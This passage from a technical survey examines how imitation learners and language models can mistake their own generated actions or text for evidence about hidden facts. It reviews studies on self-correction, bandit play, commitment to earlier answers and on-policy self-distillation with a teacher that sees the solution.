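Training requires interaction or another source of information when the recordings are short, when θ changes during an episode, or when the expert doesn't try important actions. The practical algorithm of Vuorio and colleagues interacts with the environment, so its success is compatible with either view.

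### Removing noise with instrumental variables

Several later methods also learn from confounded recordings without querying the expert, but most address a different problem. One group uses instrumental variables, which *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* illustrates with airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise during holidays, so a naive learner may conclude that higher prices increase sales. Fuel costs can serve as an instrument because they change prices without affecting holiday demand, so the price changes they cause can be used to measure the effect of price alone.

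*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* applies this to imitation. In its version of the airline example, the experts set a profit margin using their knowledge of seasons and events, which are missing from the data. The price also includes fluctuating operating costs that the experts don't know at the time. Of these hidden variables, the seasons and events correspond to θ, and the operating costs are noise that can create false associations between states and actions.

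The method assumes that this noise adds to the expert's intended action, and that noise at one time is independent of noise k steps earlier. The history up to k steps ago, hₜ₋ₖ, can then serve as the instrument. The policy π(hₜ) has to satisfy

E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

In other words, its errors must average to zero given the older history. One network learns to generate continuations of that history, and another learns to predict the expert's action from those continuations. With 40 recordings of 500 steps each, the method did better than behaviour cloning on a simulated ticket-pricing task and three simulated robots. Its advantage shrank as k grew, because older history is less informative about the present.

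However, the method does not prevent delusions. Its target policy is the expert's average action given the full history, with all past actions treated as the expert's. If the noise is zero, behaviour cloning learns the same policy. The experiments include both the noise and a target speed that only the expert knows, so the improvement over behaviour cloning does not show that the method handles self-generated actions.

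A practical weakness of this approach is that someone has to know which variable is a valid instrument. In *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) construct a test to find one in the data, then learn a policy either with a simulator or offline. Their confounders can influence actions over several time steps. The method again aims to correct a bias in the recorded relation between states and actions. Stopping the imitator from treating its own actions as the expert's is a separate task.

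### Experts who sometimes act at random

Another approach adds randomness to the demonstrations. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) studies groups of agents whose hidden intentions coordinate their actions. A model trained on such demonstrations may attribute an effect to the wrong agent's action. To help the model separate the effects of different agents' actions, each agent acts at random with probability σ and otherwise follows its expert policy. If σ is zero, the intentions may completely determine the actions, and the recordings then never show what one agent's action does without the others'.

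Ghosh assumes that intentions affect the next state only through the agents' actions. Let aᵢ be one agent's action, b the actions of the others, H the history and s′ the next state. The effect of intervening on aᵢ is then

P(s′ | do(aᵢ), H) = Σ_b P(s′ | aᵢ, b, H) × P(b | H)

The last factor does not include aᵢ, so the agent's current action provides no evidence about what the others are about to do, which removes one possible delusion. But H still contains the agent's earlier actions, which in the recordings are evidence about the shared intention. If an imitator produced those actions, the same formula could mislead it. The result is also a model of the environment, so it does not by itself determine how the expert would act.

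In three coordination tasks with two to four agents, errors in recovering the causal structure fell as σ increased. Under adversarial policies unlike those in the demonstrations, the model's error fell by up to a factor of about 100. Across 1,240 trained models, Ghosh found that the link between a more accurate causal graph and better predictions disappeared after accounting for σ. This suggests that the better predictions came mostly from the random actions in the data.

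Random actions could also help when the expert is deterministic. If an expert who knows where the prize is picks a box at random in a fifth of the rounds, it opens the wrong one in a tenth of all rounds. Long recordings would then show what each box contains, as the theorem of Vuorio and colleagues requires. An engineer who knows σ can also subtract the random choices to recover the expert's intended policy: (0.9 − 0.2 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 1. But adding random actions only works for new demonstrations, and it requires the expert to make deliberate mistakes, which may be unacceptable on a real road.

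## Language models that read their own text as evidence

The text that language models train on also records the work of experts, because its writers knew things they did not write down. Someone who writes "today's soup is lentil" has usually seen the menu, so a model that predicts such text should go on to predict lentils. If the model wrote the sentence itself as a guess, the same prediction is a delusion, because the guess is not evidence about the soup.

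Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined conversation between a customer and a fast-food AI. The customer asks what is on the menu, and the AI says cheeseburgers. The customer objects that it's tacos, and the AI agrees. When the customer asks again, the AI still says cheeseburgers. A shorter exchange shows how the error could arise.

### A conversation of four words

Suppose the user supplies the first word, x₁, the model supplies the second, x₂, and the user supplies the third, x₃. The model now has to predict the fourth. Here θ stands for anything the human writers knew, intended or felt that the model cannot see. If people had written all three words, each would be evidence about θ:

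P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₂ | θ, x₁) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

The model chose x₂ without access to θ, so Ortega and colleagues treat it as an intervention:

P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

The factor P(x₂ | θ, x₁) is gone. As with the statistician's simulated number, the second word still appears in the last factor because a "No" means little without the statement it rejects. In both cases, the prediction for the fourth word is P(x₄ | θ, x₁, x₂, x₃) averaged over θ, but with different weights.

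Suppose a restaurant serves one dish a day, cheeseburgers or tacos, equally often. In the training text, an employee who has seen the menu names the right dish 95 per cent of the time. Customers reply "No" to a right answer 2 per cent of the time and to a wrong one 40 per cent of the time. The customer opens with "Menu?", which is equally likely whichever dish is served. The model guesses "cheeseburgers", and the customer replies "No".

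| Dish today | Prior | Employee says "cheeseburgers" | Customer replies "No" | Weight when conditioning | Weight when intervening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheeseburgers | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.0095 | 0.01 |
| Tacos | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.0100 | 0.20 |

Intervening gives cheeseburgers a probability of 0.01 / 0.21, or about 0.05. Conditioning gives 0.0095 / 0.0195, or about 0.49, so the model's guess almost cancels the customer's correction. If the customer had pasted in the whole menu, the guess would hardly matter. Ortega and colleagues expect a large difference only when the observations provide little information about θ and the model cannot collect more.

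The calculation explains only part of the imagined dialogue. By the time the customer asks again, the AI has said "cheeseburgers" once and "tacos" once. If both sentences count equally as evidence, they cancel out, and the customer's correction should still favour tacos. The AI's return to cheeseburgers would need another explanation, such as a strong prior for cheeseburgers or a failure to use the earlier turns.

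Douglas and colleagues define the problem in language models as treating previously generated tokens (words or pieces of words) as evidence for states the model does not directly observe. In their example, a model answers a question about a research paper without knowing who wrote it and guesses "Maxwell". The text now names Maxwell as the author, so the model may go on to add details that fit him. Errors that grow over a long answer can look the same, but they may also have other causes, such as inputs unlike the training data.

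### Facts and choices

If a model treated every word it wrote as an intervention, it would avoid the mistake about the menu but could no longer write a coherent novel. Suppose crime novelists decide in advance who did it, choosing the butler half the time and the gardener half the time, and 90 per cent of their clues point to the culprit. A model trained on these novels writes a first clue that points to the butler. If it conditions on the clue, the probability that the butler did it rises to 0.9, and the next clue points to him with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it treats the clue as an intervention, the probability that the butler did it stays at 0.5, and later clues are as likely to point to the gardener as to the butler.

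A conditional policy again acts like an expert with a secret chosen at random before the start. This was a fault in the bandit because one arm was already the best. The new novel has no culprit until the text provides one, so either culprit works as long as the text stays consistent.

The difference comes from the causal order, as it did when a mechanism dropped the prize into whichever box somebody picked. Today's dish was fixed before the model wrote anything, so the text can't change it. The culprit depends on what the model writes, so the causal arrow runs from the text to θ, and intervening on the text leaves that arrow in place. In practice, one can tell the cases apart by asking whether θ would have been different if the model had written something else.

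By this test, the topic, tone and plot of a text are choices, and so are the variable names in a program. The author of a paper and the date of a battle are facts. The user's intention is also a fact, because the user formed it before the model replied, and the model's guess about it is not evidence. One sentence can contain both a choice and a factual claim. A model that writes "I'll illustrate this with the 1998 trial" has chosen an example and should keep to it, but it has also implied that there was a trial in 1998, and its own sentence is not evidence for that.

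A rule that treats all the user's words as evidence and all the model's words as interventions is therefore too simple. The model has to use its own sentences as evidence about its plan but not about the world.

### What later training changes

Either party in a dialogue may produce any word, so a model would have to learn every word both as an observation and as an intervention, as Ortega and colleagues point out. Plain text does not show whether a given word is an observation or an intervention. Chat models receive special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins, which gives them the information they need to make this distinction, but they still have to learn to use it.

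Engineers usually begin by fine-tuning the model on example conversations in which people or other models wrote the assistant's turns, which is behaviour cloning again. If those writers looked up their answers, the marker for the assistant's turn becomes a sign of a well-informed author. The marker could then strengthen a delusion, because the model's own guesses follow the same marker.

Reinforcement learning works differently because the model writes the answers itself and then receives a reward. Its guesses are right only as often as its own information allows. Suppose the model names a paper's author correctly 40 per cent of the time and can then keep or withdraw the name. If the reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a withdrawal, keeping the name yields 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average. Training therefore pushes the model towards withdrawing, even if a sentence naming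 the author would almost always have been right in human-written text.

What the model learns depends on the reward. If wrong answers aren't penalized, standing by the guess earns 0.4 and withdrawing it earns 0, so training teaches the model to stand by it. The same could happen if human raters can't check the answer and prefer a confident one.

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a predictive model on its own actions removes auto-suggestive delusions, along with a related error about the model's own future actions. They suggest this is one reason reinforcement learning from human feedback makes language models more capable. Their proof concerns small formal decision problems with a reward at the end, and their experiments use simple games. They hope to extend the results to language models, where both failures are harder to measure.

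The retraining has to include feedback from outside the model. Ortega and colleagues consider the extreme case in which a large amount of a model's own text enters its training data, and conclude that retraining on it would only confirm the delusions. A model could learn something about the menu from a thousand conversations in which customers reply, but not from a thousand pages it generated about cheeseburgers.

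### Repeating frequent actions

To find out whether language models have these delusions, we need to distinguish them from copying, because both make a model repeat what it has written. A deluded model also changes the probability it assigns to θ, which should affect its answers to other questions about θ. After guessing "Maxwell", for example, it should give different answers about the author's nationality or other papers, even when the question doesn't mention the name. A model that only copies would repeat the name but leave its other answers unchanged.

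Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, on bandits described in text. The prompt presented a series of earlier pulls and their rewards as the model's own. A random policy had generated these pulls, and the researchers then repeated the last one up to 100 times. With ten arms, the 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent arm 96 per cent of the time, even when its rewards were low. The model's choice became more certain as the repetitions increased. The 27-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent arm only 14 per cent of the time.

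The small model's growing certainty resembles the bandit calculation, in which each pull counts as evidence that the arm is good. Schmied and colleagues instead compare it to the copycat problem in behaviour cloning, and suggest that it comes from supervised pretraining. Their test can't distinguish between the two explanations, because they measured the probabilities of the model's choices but not its estimates of the rewards.

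The largest model had a different problem. It usually pulled the best-paying arm it had already tried, and it tried only 65 per cent of the ten arms over 50 rounds. When the researchers asked it to choose by a standard formula that favours promising but little-tried arms, it calculated the right arm 87 per cent of the time. But even when it calculated correctly, it pulled that arm only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it pulled the best-paying arm it had tried so far. A delusion would have distorted the calculation, so delusion does not explain this behaviour well.

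Schmied and colleagues then fine-tuned the small model by reinforcement learning on its own reasoning and choices. When the prompt contained up to ten repetitions, the share of choices going to the most frequent arm fell from 70 to 35 per cent, though it stayed high after many repetitions. The drop is consistent with Douglas and colleagues' account, but rewards discourage useless repetition whether it comes from a delusion or from copying.

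They also fine-tuned the small model on 32,000 recorded games played by an algorithm that uses the same formula, and the resulting clone did about as well as the algorithm. The theory predicts this because the algorithm's choices depend only on the visible pulls and rewards, so there is no θ for the clone to form a delusion about.

### Seeing one's own answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, came closer to testing whether a model takes its own answer as evidence. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a later Google model, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt offered advice from another model with a stated accuracy, then asked for a final answer. The researchers invented this other model so they could set its advice and accuracy. The second prompt showed Gemma's first answer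 in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the rest.

The model changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5 per cent of the time when it was hidden. When the first answer was visible, the model never changed it if the advice agreed or was blank.

Sticking to an answer is reasonable if there is no new information, so these figures alone do not show a delusion. But seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it. That is a mistake, because the answer came from information the model already had about the city. The rise could still be due to copying, because the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the letter "a" or "b" after the words "My final answer is:", and a tendency to repeat a visible letter would raise that probability.

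When Kumaran and colleagues attributed the first answer to another model, showing it no longer had an effect, with rates of change of 33.2 and 31.3 per cent. If the model were simply copying any visible letter, the letter's source should not have mattered, so copying cannot be the whole explanation. Delusion does not fit neatly either, because a model that uses its context as evidence should also be influenced by another model's answer, which may contain new information. Kumaran and colleagues propose that the model tends to stay consistent with its earlier commitments. A model trained to predict human conversation could learn this tendency without any false belief about the city, because people usually stand by what they have just said.

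### Errors in the model's own turn

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors in either the user's message or the model's own turn and compared how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is the relative drop in success when the error is in the model's own turn. If a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time when the error is the user's and 20 per cent when it is its own, the blind spot is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75 per cent. The average across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5 per cent.

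An interventional policy would instead treat the user's statement as possible evidence and its own as none, so it should correct itself more readily than it corrects the user. But some of the questions were as easy as 1 + 1, which the model can answer correctly without knowing any hidden fact. A delusion like the one in the boxes example cannot easily explain why the model leaves its own answer of 3 uncorrected.

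Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data that contain few corrections. In several common fine-tuning datasets, the median example contains none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two large datasets for reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0 per cent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3 per cent without any fine-tuning.

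The effect of "Wait" shows that the models could often find the right answer. It also fits the view that they continue a text as its likely author would, since a person who writes "Wait" has often noticed a mistake. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that several methods improve self-correction but don't formally explain why a model has more trouble detecting an error in a token it produced itself.

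The experiment has two limits. Moving the error changes whether the model continues its own turn or starts a new one, and Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate authorship from position. The main figure also comes from errors the researcher inserted. When a user's message contained errors that the models had made themselves and left uncorrected, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. Some of the errors they missed may involve facts the models lacked, and a delusion would be most likely in those cases.

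### Reasoning as evidence and as working memory

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them much more of their own text to condition on. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a grid where the model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model saw the whole grid at each step, but none of its earlier moves.

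In one experiment, researchers paired the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move, then forced the language model to choose a move. On average, the model gave the move from the second decision a probability between 0.60 and 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning they included. It gave the move it had originally made on that grid a probability between 0.13 and 0.17.

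In a second test, the researchers added one sentence to the model's reasoning, saying that its second-favourite move was correct. The model always switched to that move when the move it would otherwise have made had a probability below 0.7, and switched 62.5 per cent of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its preferred move only 9.6 per cent of the time.

The added sentence names the move, so copying could explain much of the second result. But the model's preferences can also develop without a move to copy. In ordinary reasoning, the average probability of the move the model eventually chose rose from 0.35 near the start to 0.92 near the end, even when Okcu and colleagues counted only text before a move first appeared as a decision.

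The grid hid nothing and it made sense for the model to rely on its written reasoning, so none of this establishes a delusion. A network can do only a limited amount of computation for each word, and written reasoning stores intermediate results for later use. If the model has worked out that a wall blocks the way left, it should use that result instead of starting again. The Bayesian calculation leaves out this use of text because it assumes that the model has already drawn every conclusion its information allows. In practice, a model's own sentence can be useful evidence if it records a computation, but not if it records a guess about something the model had no information about.

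### Could language models be solipsistic?

In *Scrutinizing the foundations* (2024, in the philosophy journal *Synthese*), Esanu asks whether auto-suggestive delusions could make language models "solipsistic", meaning that they gradually lose contact with the world as their own output replaces observation. In one of her examples, an expert calls the fire brigade only when there is a fire, so every recorded call ends with a fire put out. An imitator that calls when there is no fire still predicts that the brigade will put one out, and may keep calling.

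Esanu compares this to Wittgenstein's argument about private language. If only one speaker could know the rules of a language, that speaker could not tell following a rule from seeming to follow it, so there would be no rule. The deluded imitator with the two boxes is in a similar position, because it predicts a prize whichever box it opens. Esanu accepts that a truly private language is impossible. She argues only that models may develop one in a weak sense, by drifting systematically further from human usage each time they train on their own text.

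The retraining argument by Ortega and colleagues does not by itself show that delusions grow when a model is retrained on its own text. A model that learns perfectly from a very large sample of its text reproduces the probabilities it started with, so its delusions persist without growing. Progressive drift needs another cause, such as small samples or selecting the stranger outputs for training.

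Behavioural evidence also fits poorly with solipsism. Kumaran and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them compared with advice that agreed, which suggests that they weigh evidence badly but still respond to outside input.

Esanu gives an example from real use in which ChatGPT's list of references credits Wittgenstein with *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, a book about him by Saul Kripke. This may be a delusion, because people who compile such lists normally have a particular work in mind when they write an author's name, whereas the model may write the name first and then add a title to fit it. But the model may instead have learned a strong association between the name and the title. To distinguish the two explanations, someone could supply the author's name in the user's message and see whether the model makes the same mistake.

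In discussing remedies, she presents teacher forcing as similar to counterfactual teaching, but teacher forcing is a form of the opposite method, factual teaching, in which the model always continues from the recorded word instead of its own. She also argues that both teacher forcing and counterfactual teaching need a recurrent network, but Ortega and colleagues explicitly allow a transformer, the architecture behind most language models.

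## Language models taught by a teacher that sees the answer

Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who can respond to whatever the learner has written, which for a language model can mean responding at hundreds of points in every attempt. In early 2026, several research groups began to use the model itself as the expert. They show one copy of the model the solution to a problem, and train another copy, which sees only the problem, to match the first copy's predictions. This is called on-policy self-distillation, where distillation means training one model to reproduce another model's probabilities.

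### One model in two roles

The copy in training is the student, and the copy that sees the solution is the teacher. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the method, describe the usual procedure for mathematics:

1. The student receives a problem x and writes an attempt of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher receives x, a reference solution r and the student's attempt. At each position in the attempt, it computes a probability q(v) for every token v that could come next. It writes nothing of its own.
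3. The student computes its own probabilities p(v) at the same positions, without r.
4. The loss at each position is the relative entropy Σ_v q(v) log [q(v)/p(v)], averaged over the attempt.
5. Training adjusts the student to lower this loss, while the teacher keeps the model's original parameters.

The student therefore gets a correction at every token, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives it one reward for the whole attempt.

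The teacher corresponds to the expert who knows θ, with r replacing θ and the student's unfinished attempt serving as the history. It is no more skilled than the student but has more information. In counterfactual teaching, the expert names a single action, while this teacher supplies a distribution q over actions. The student's best prediction is the same in both cases, because an expert who drew actions from q would name each action v with frequency q(v).

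Engineers could instead let the teacher write solutions and train the student to clone them. This would be behaviour cloning again, and the factor P(y | x, r) would make the text so far, y, evidence about r. A teacher that has seen the answer 14 might write early that the answer must be even. A clone learns that such sentences are reliable, so it may rely on one that it wrote as a guess. In on-policy training, the student writes the guess itself, and the teacher's next-token probabilities can favour a correction.

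### The privileged imitation gap

The student can give only one set of probabilities after a given prefix, while the teacher's probabilities depend on r. Write q_r for the teacher's distribution when it sees r, and q̄ for the average of these distributions, weighted by P(r | prefix). To find the student's best choice, we can split the logarithm in the loss:

log [q_r(v)/p(v)] = log [q_r(v)/q̄(v)] + log [q̄(v)/p(v)]

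Write D(q, p) for the relative entropy in step 4. Averaging over the teacher's tokens and then over r gives

average of D(q_r, p) = average of D(q_r, q̄) + D(q̄, p)

Only the last term depends on the student, and it is zero when p = q̄, so the student does best by matching the teacher's average. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, call the remaining loss the privileged imitation gap. It equals the mutual information between the teacher's next token and r, which is how much that token would reveal about r on average.

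Suppose half of the possible solutions begin by factoring and half by substitution, and the teacher gives probability 0.9 to the method in the solution it sees and 0.1 to the other. The student's best choice is the average of the teacher's distributions, which gives 0.5 to each method. This leaves a loss of 0.53 bits that training can't remove. The student is also less certain than the teacher, with an entropy of 1 bit instead of 0.47. Hossain and colleagues prove that the average distribution is always at least as uncertain as the teacher's distributions are on average.

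The proof needs care when applied to mathematics. Each problem in the training data has one reference solution, so a sufficiently capable student could work out r from x, as Hossain and colleagues acknowledge, and there would then be no gap. In practice, r contains information that the student could derive in principle but often doesn't.

The usual software also caps each token's contribution to the loss at 0.05, but the proof assumes no cap. A token reaches the cap when the teacher gives it much more probability than the student does. Its contribution then stops changing, so the teacher no longer raises its probability. On sample attempts, the cap removed 94 to 97 per cent of the positive part of the loss.

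### What the teacher can do with the answer

Hossain and colleagues measured the teacher's advantage in Qwen3-1.7B, an open 1.7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They cut off the student's attempts at five points, from 10 to 90 per cent of their length, and let the model continue with different information in its prompt. The table shows the share of continuations that reached the right answer, for this model and the 4-billion-parameter version.

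| Information besides the problem | Failed attempts, 1.7B | Failed attempts, 4B | Correct attempts, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reference solution | 77% | 67% | 99% |
| Final answer only | 61% | 59% | 98% |
| Solution with the answer removed | 59% | 57% | 95% |
| Solution to another problem | 32% | 37% | 91% |
| Teacher's prompt with an empty reference | 37% | 41% | 94% |
| None (student alone) | 37% | 50% | 95% |

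The empty reference, which keeps the rest of the teacher's prompt, gave the smaller model no advantage, so the 40-point difference on failed attempts comes from the content of the solution. For the 4B model, the prompt alone lowered success by 9 points and the content added 26, which left the teacher with a net advantage of 17 points.

Part of the advantage comes from just reading the answer. The answer is hard to remove because it may appear elsewhere in the solution. In cases where it didn't appear elsewhere, the remaining reasoning raised success by 13 points for the 1.7B model and 1 point for the 4B model.

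The attempts counted as "failed" include unfinished ones. During training of the smaller model, 62 per cent of attempts reached the token limit without an answer, and only about 10 per cent gave a wrong one. This helps explain why the student alone could turn so many failed attempts into correct answers when it was allowed to continue.

Since the teacher's advantage is largest on failed attempts, Hossain and colleagues tried training only on successful ones. Their method, OASIS, samples eight attempts at each problem and keeps the shortest one with the right answer. Instead of the reference solution, the teacher sees another of the student's attempts, usually a failed one. Averaged over three mathematics competitions, ordinary self-distillation improved the 1.7B, 4B and 8B models by 3.05, 1.98 and 0.14 percentage points, while OASIS improved them by 3.64, 3.84 and 3.19.

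This is only weak evidence that the privileged imitation gap limits ordinary self-distillation, because OASIS generated about sixteen times as much text and used the final answers to select attempts. When ordinary self-distillation trained on more problems, it nearly matched OASIS on the 4B model, scoring 63.6 per cent against 63.7.

Selecting attempts by their outcome could also bring delusions back. Suppose the student opens one of the two boxes at random, and training keeps only the episodes in which it finds the prize. A teacher given θ would confirm the student's choice in every remaining episode, and the student would learn to treat its own guesses as evidence of where the prize is. The risk is smaller in mathematics, because the student can check a derivation against the problem.

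### Training on the teacher's own traces

In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) train a student on text the teacher wrote. They wanted to learn from advanced commercial models whose developers reveal the models' actions but hide their reasoning. The privileged information is a record of a stronger model's successful actions, such as the tools it used and the inputs it gave them. In other versions, it is only the names of the tools, or a hint that the model in training wrote after reading the record.

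In their main method, π-Distill, one set of parameters serves as both teacher and student. The teacher attempts each task with the privileged information, and training adjusts it to increase

reward − β × D(teacher, student)

The second term penalizes the teacher for actions the student would be unlikely to take. The student trains on the same attempts without seeing the privileged information. Its training raises the probability of high-reward attempts, and a similar penalty keeps it close to the teacher. A weight α sets how much of the training goes to each role.

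Across three models, the method did better on travel planning and simulated customer service than the usual combination of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, even when that combination could use the stronger model's full reasoning.

But the student learns from histories that an informed teacher produced, so it could learn the conditional policy. For example, a customer-service teacher that has the right order number in its prompt might use it without asking the customer. The number is always right in the teacher's successful attempts, so a student might learn from them to trust an order number it had made up.

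The penalty on the teacher reduces this risk. If the teacher's text did not depend on r at all, it would carry no evidence about r, so it could not cause a delusion. A tool's response can also expose a wrong number. The comparison of task success does not show how well these protections work, because it doesn't measure whether the student trusts its own guesses.

Penaloza and colleagues also test an on-policy version, in which the student makes the attempts and receives the reward. This version uses D(student, teacher) instead of D(teacher, student), which changes how the student compromises between the teacher's different distributions. If we ignore the reward and consider one token at a time, the best p(v) is proportional to the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities rather than equal to their ordinary average.

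Suppose a student can open either box or look inside first. The teacher gives 0.89 to the right box, 0.01 to the wrong one and 0.10 to looking. The ordinary average gives looking a probability of 0.10, while the geometric mean gives it 0.35 after normalisation. The geometric mean raises the probability of an action to which the teacher gives a reasonable probability wherever the prize is. The geometric mean wouldn't help much if the teacher almost never looked.

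### A perfect teacher with nothing to teach

Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, prove that a teacher can succeed every time and still teach the student nothing. In their example, the student writes a string of T bits, and a checker accepts only the string of all zeros and the string of all ones. The student initially chooses each bit by tossing a fair coin, so its probability of success is

2 × (1/2)^T = 2^(1−T)

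For T = 10, this is 1/512.

The teacher sees the student's completed string and gives probability 1 to its last bit, B, at every position. If the teacher writes a string by itself, it repeats B ten times and always passes.

At position t, the student has its first t − 1 bits, but B comes from a later coin toss and is independent of them. Averaged over B, the teacher's distribution is 1/2 for zero and 1/2 for one. The student already gives these probabilities, so its policy does not change at any position and its success rate stays at 1/512. The loss is a full bit at every position, and all of it is privileged imitation gap. A large disagreement between teacher and student therefore does not guarantee that the student has anything to learn.

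Cloning the teacher's own strings would solve the task. Half of them would be ten zeros and half would be ten ones, so the clone would choose its first bit at random and then repeat it. It would pass every time. The clone treats its first bit as evidence about B, but this does no harm because the checker accepts either string, so the clone can choose either bit as long as it is consistent.

The bit would be a fact if the environment fixed B beforehand and the checker accepted only repetitions of B. After its first bit, the clone would always be certain what the rest of the correct string was, but it would pass only half the time. That is still much better than the coin-tossing student, which would pass once in 1,024 attempts.

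The example also depends on a teacher that ignores what the student has written. If the student starts with 1 and B is 0, the teacher recommends 0 next, and following that advice makes success impossible. The teacher is perfect only when it writes the answer from the start, but counterfactual teaching needs an expert who gives good advice in the student's situation. If the teacher recommended repeating the student's first bit, on-policy training would produce the same successful rule as cloning.

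Feng and colleagues value each possible next token by how often the student would succeed if it wrote that token and then continued as before. They find that the student can learn the average improvement in this value through distillation. In the example, recommending 1 after 1 helps exactly as much as recommending 0 after 1 hurts, so the average improvement is zero.

The PAST training method therefore adapts the teacher to the student. The teacher sees the student's completed attempt as well as the reference solution. On correct attempts, it learns to reproduce the student's probabilities. On failed attempts, it learns to find successful continuations that the student might plausibly write.

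Over three training runs on Qwen3-1.7B, PAST averaged 48.4 per cent on three mathematics competitions, compared with 42.8 per cent for ordinary self-distillation. Showing the teacher the completed attempt without adapting the teacher gave 43.4 per cent, and adapting the teacher without showing it the attempt gave 42.9 per cent. The gain therefore depended on combining the two. In a single run with the 4B model, the average rose by only 0.8 points and one of the three scores fell.

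### Disagreement about the cause of harm

On-policy self-distillation sometimes makes a model worse. Robert and Qader cite experiments by Kaur and colleagues in which models trained to reason at length lost up to 17 per cent of their original accuracy. They attribute the harm to the kind of privileged information the teacher receives, not to self-distillation itself.

In their explanation, a teacher that knows the answer rarely needs words such as "wait" and "maybe", so it gives them low probabilities. The student then writes fewer of them, although it needs them to reconsider its reasoning. Averaging over possible solutions does not solve this, because the teacher discourages hesitation whichever solution it sees. The expert who never pays to look inside a box creates the same problem.

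Robert and Qader conclude that privileged information is safe when the student could reconstruct it on its own. In a comparison they cite, a critique that rewrote only the student's incorrect steps did 5.27 points better than the full reference solution.

Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, tested whether the teacher needs to see the solution. They replaced it with the solution to a different problem and told the teacher that this other solution was not a hint. On the AIME 2024 competition, the 8B model scored 28.5 per cent before training, 45.0 per cent after ordinary self-distillation and 55.8 per cent after training with the unrelated solutions.

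With the 4B model, the student improved from 23.2 to 36.0 per cent when the teacher saw the same algebra example throughout training, even though the example's solution contained a mistake. The score instead fell to 5.2 per cent when the teacher saw a solution to 1 + 1, to 18.7 per cent when it saw examples from physics, and to 1.2 per cent when it saw only the problem. None of these contexts revealed the answer, so training can help or harm the student without the teacher seeing the answer. Each condition had only one training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

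Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, found that a difference in reasoning mode between teacher and student explains some apparent benefits. Qwen3 models can answer directly or write out long reasoning first. When the teacher used the reasoning mode and the student did not, the student's later accuracy in reasoning mode rose from 53.5 to 56.2 per cent, averaged over three models. It still rose to 55.4 per cent when the teacher had no privileged information. When both used the reasoning mode, accuracy fell to 50.7 per cent.

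They then kept the modes the same and varied what the teacher saw. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across five model settings.

| Teacher's extra information | Training attempts up to 256 tokens | Training attempts up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| Solution to another problem | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Final answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 |

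With longer attempts, showing the teacher the right solution worked no better or worse than showing it an unrelated one. In a separate test on two models, wrong final answers helped or hurt about as much as right ones. These results suggest that the privileged answer is not the only cause of the harm. Li and colleagues conclude that the method works only in narrow conditions and becomes harmful with longer attempts or more training. They also note that changing the information changes the teacher's whole prompt, so they cannot separate the effect of content from that of length.

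Davion and Rui (2026), in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared worked solutions, feedback on an earlier attempt and rephrased questions. They obtained each type from a larger model, from the original model with an answer check, and from the original model without one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each of the nine combinations on three datasets and measured how far its probabilities moved from their starting point.

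Changing the kind of information typically changed this movement per token by a factor of 7.2, while changing the information's source changed it by a factor of 1.4. However, average accuracy on earlier tasks never changed by more than 3.0 points and had little correlation with movement per token, so movement alone does not show harm.

The studies control for different things, which accounts for part of the disagreement.

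| Study | What it varied | What it held fixed | What it leaves unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, test of continuations | Content of the reference | The surrounding teacher's prompt, in the empty-reference control | How each kind of content affects a student after training |
| Ichihara and colleagues | Which solution the teacher saw | Student's prompt and loss, with matched reasoning modes for the 4B and 8B models | Variation between training runs |
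| Li and colleagues | Relevance and detail of the information | Reasoning mode, in the main comparison | Content versus prompt length |
| Davion and Rui | Kind and source of the information | Model, loss and amount of training | Content versus format, and variation between training runs |

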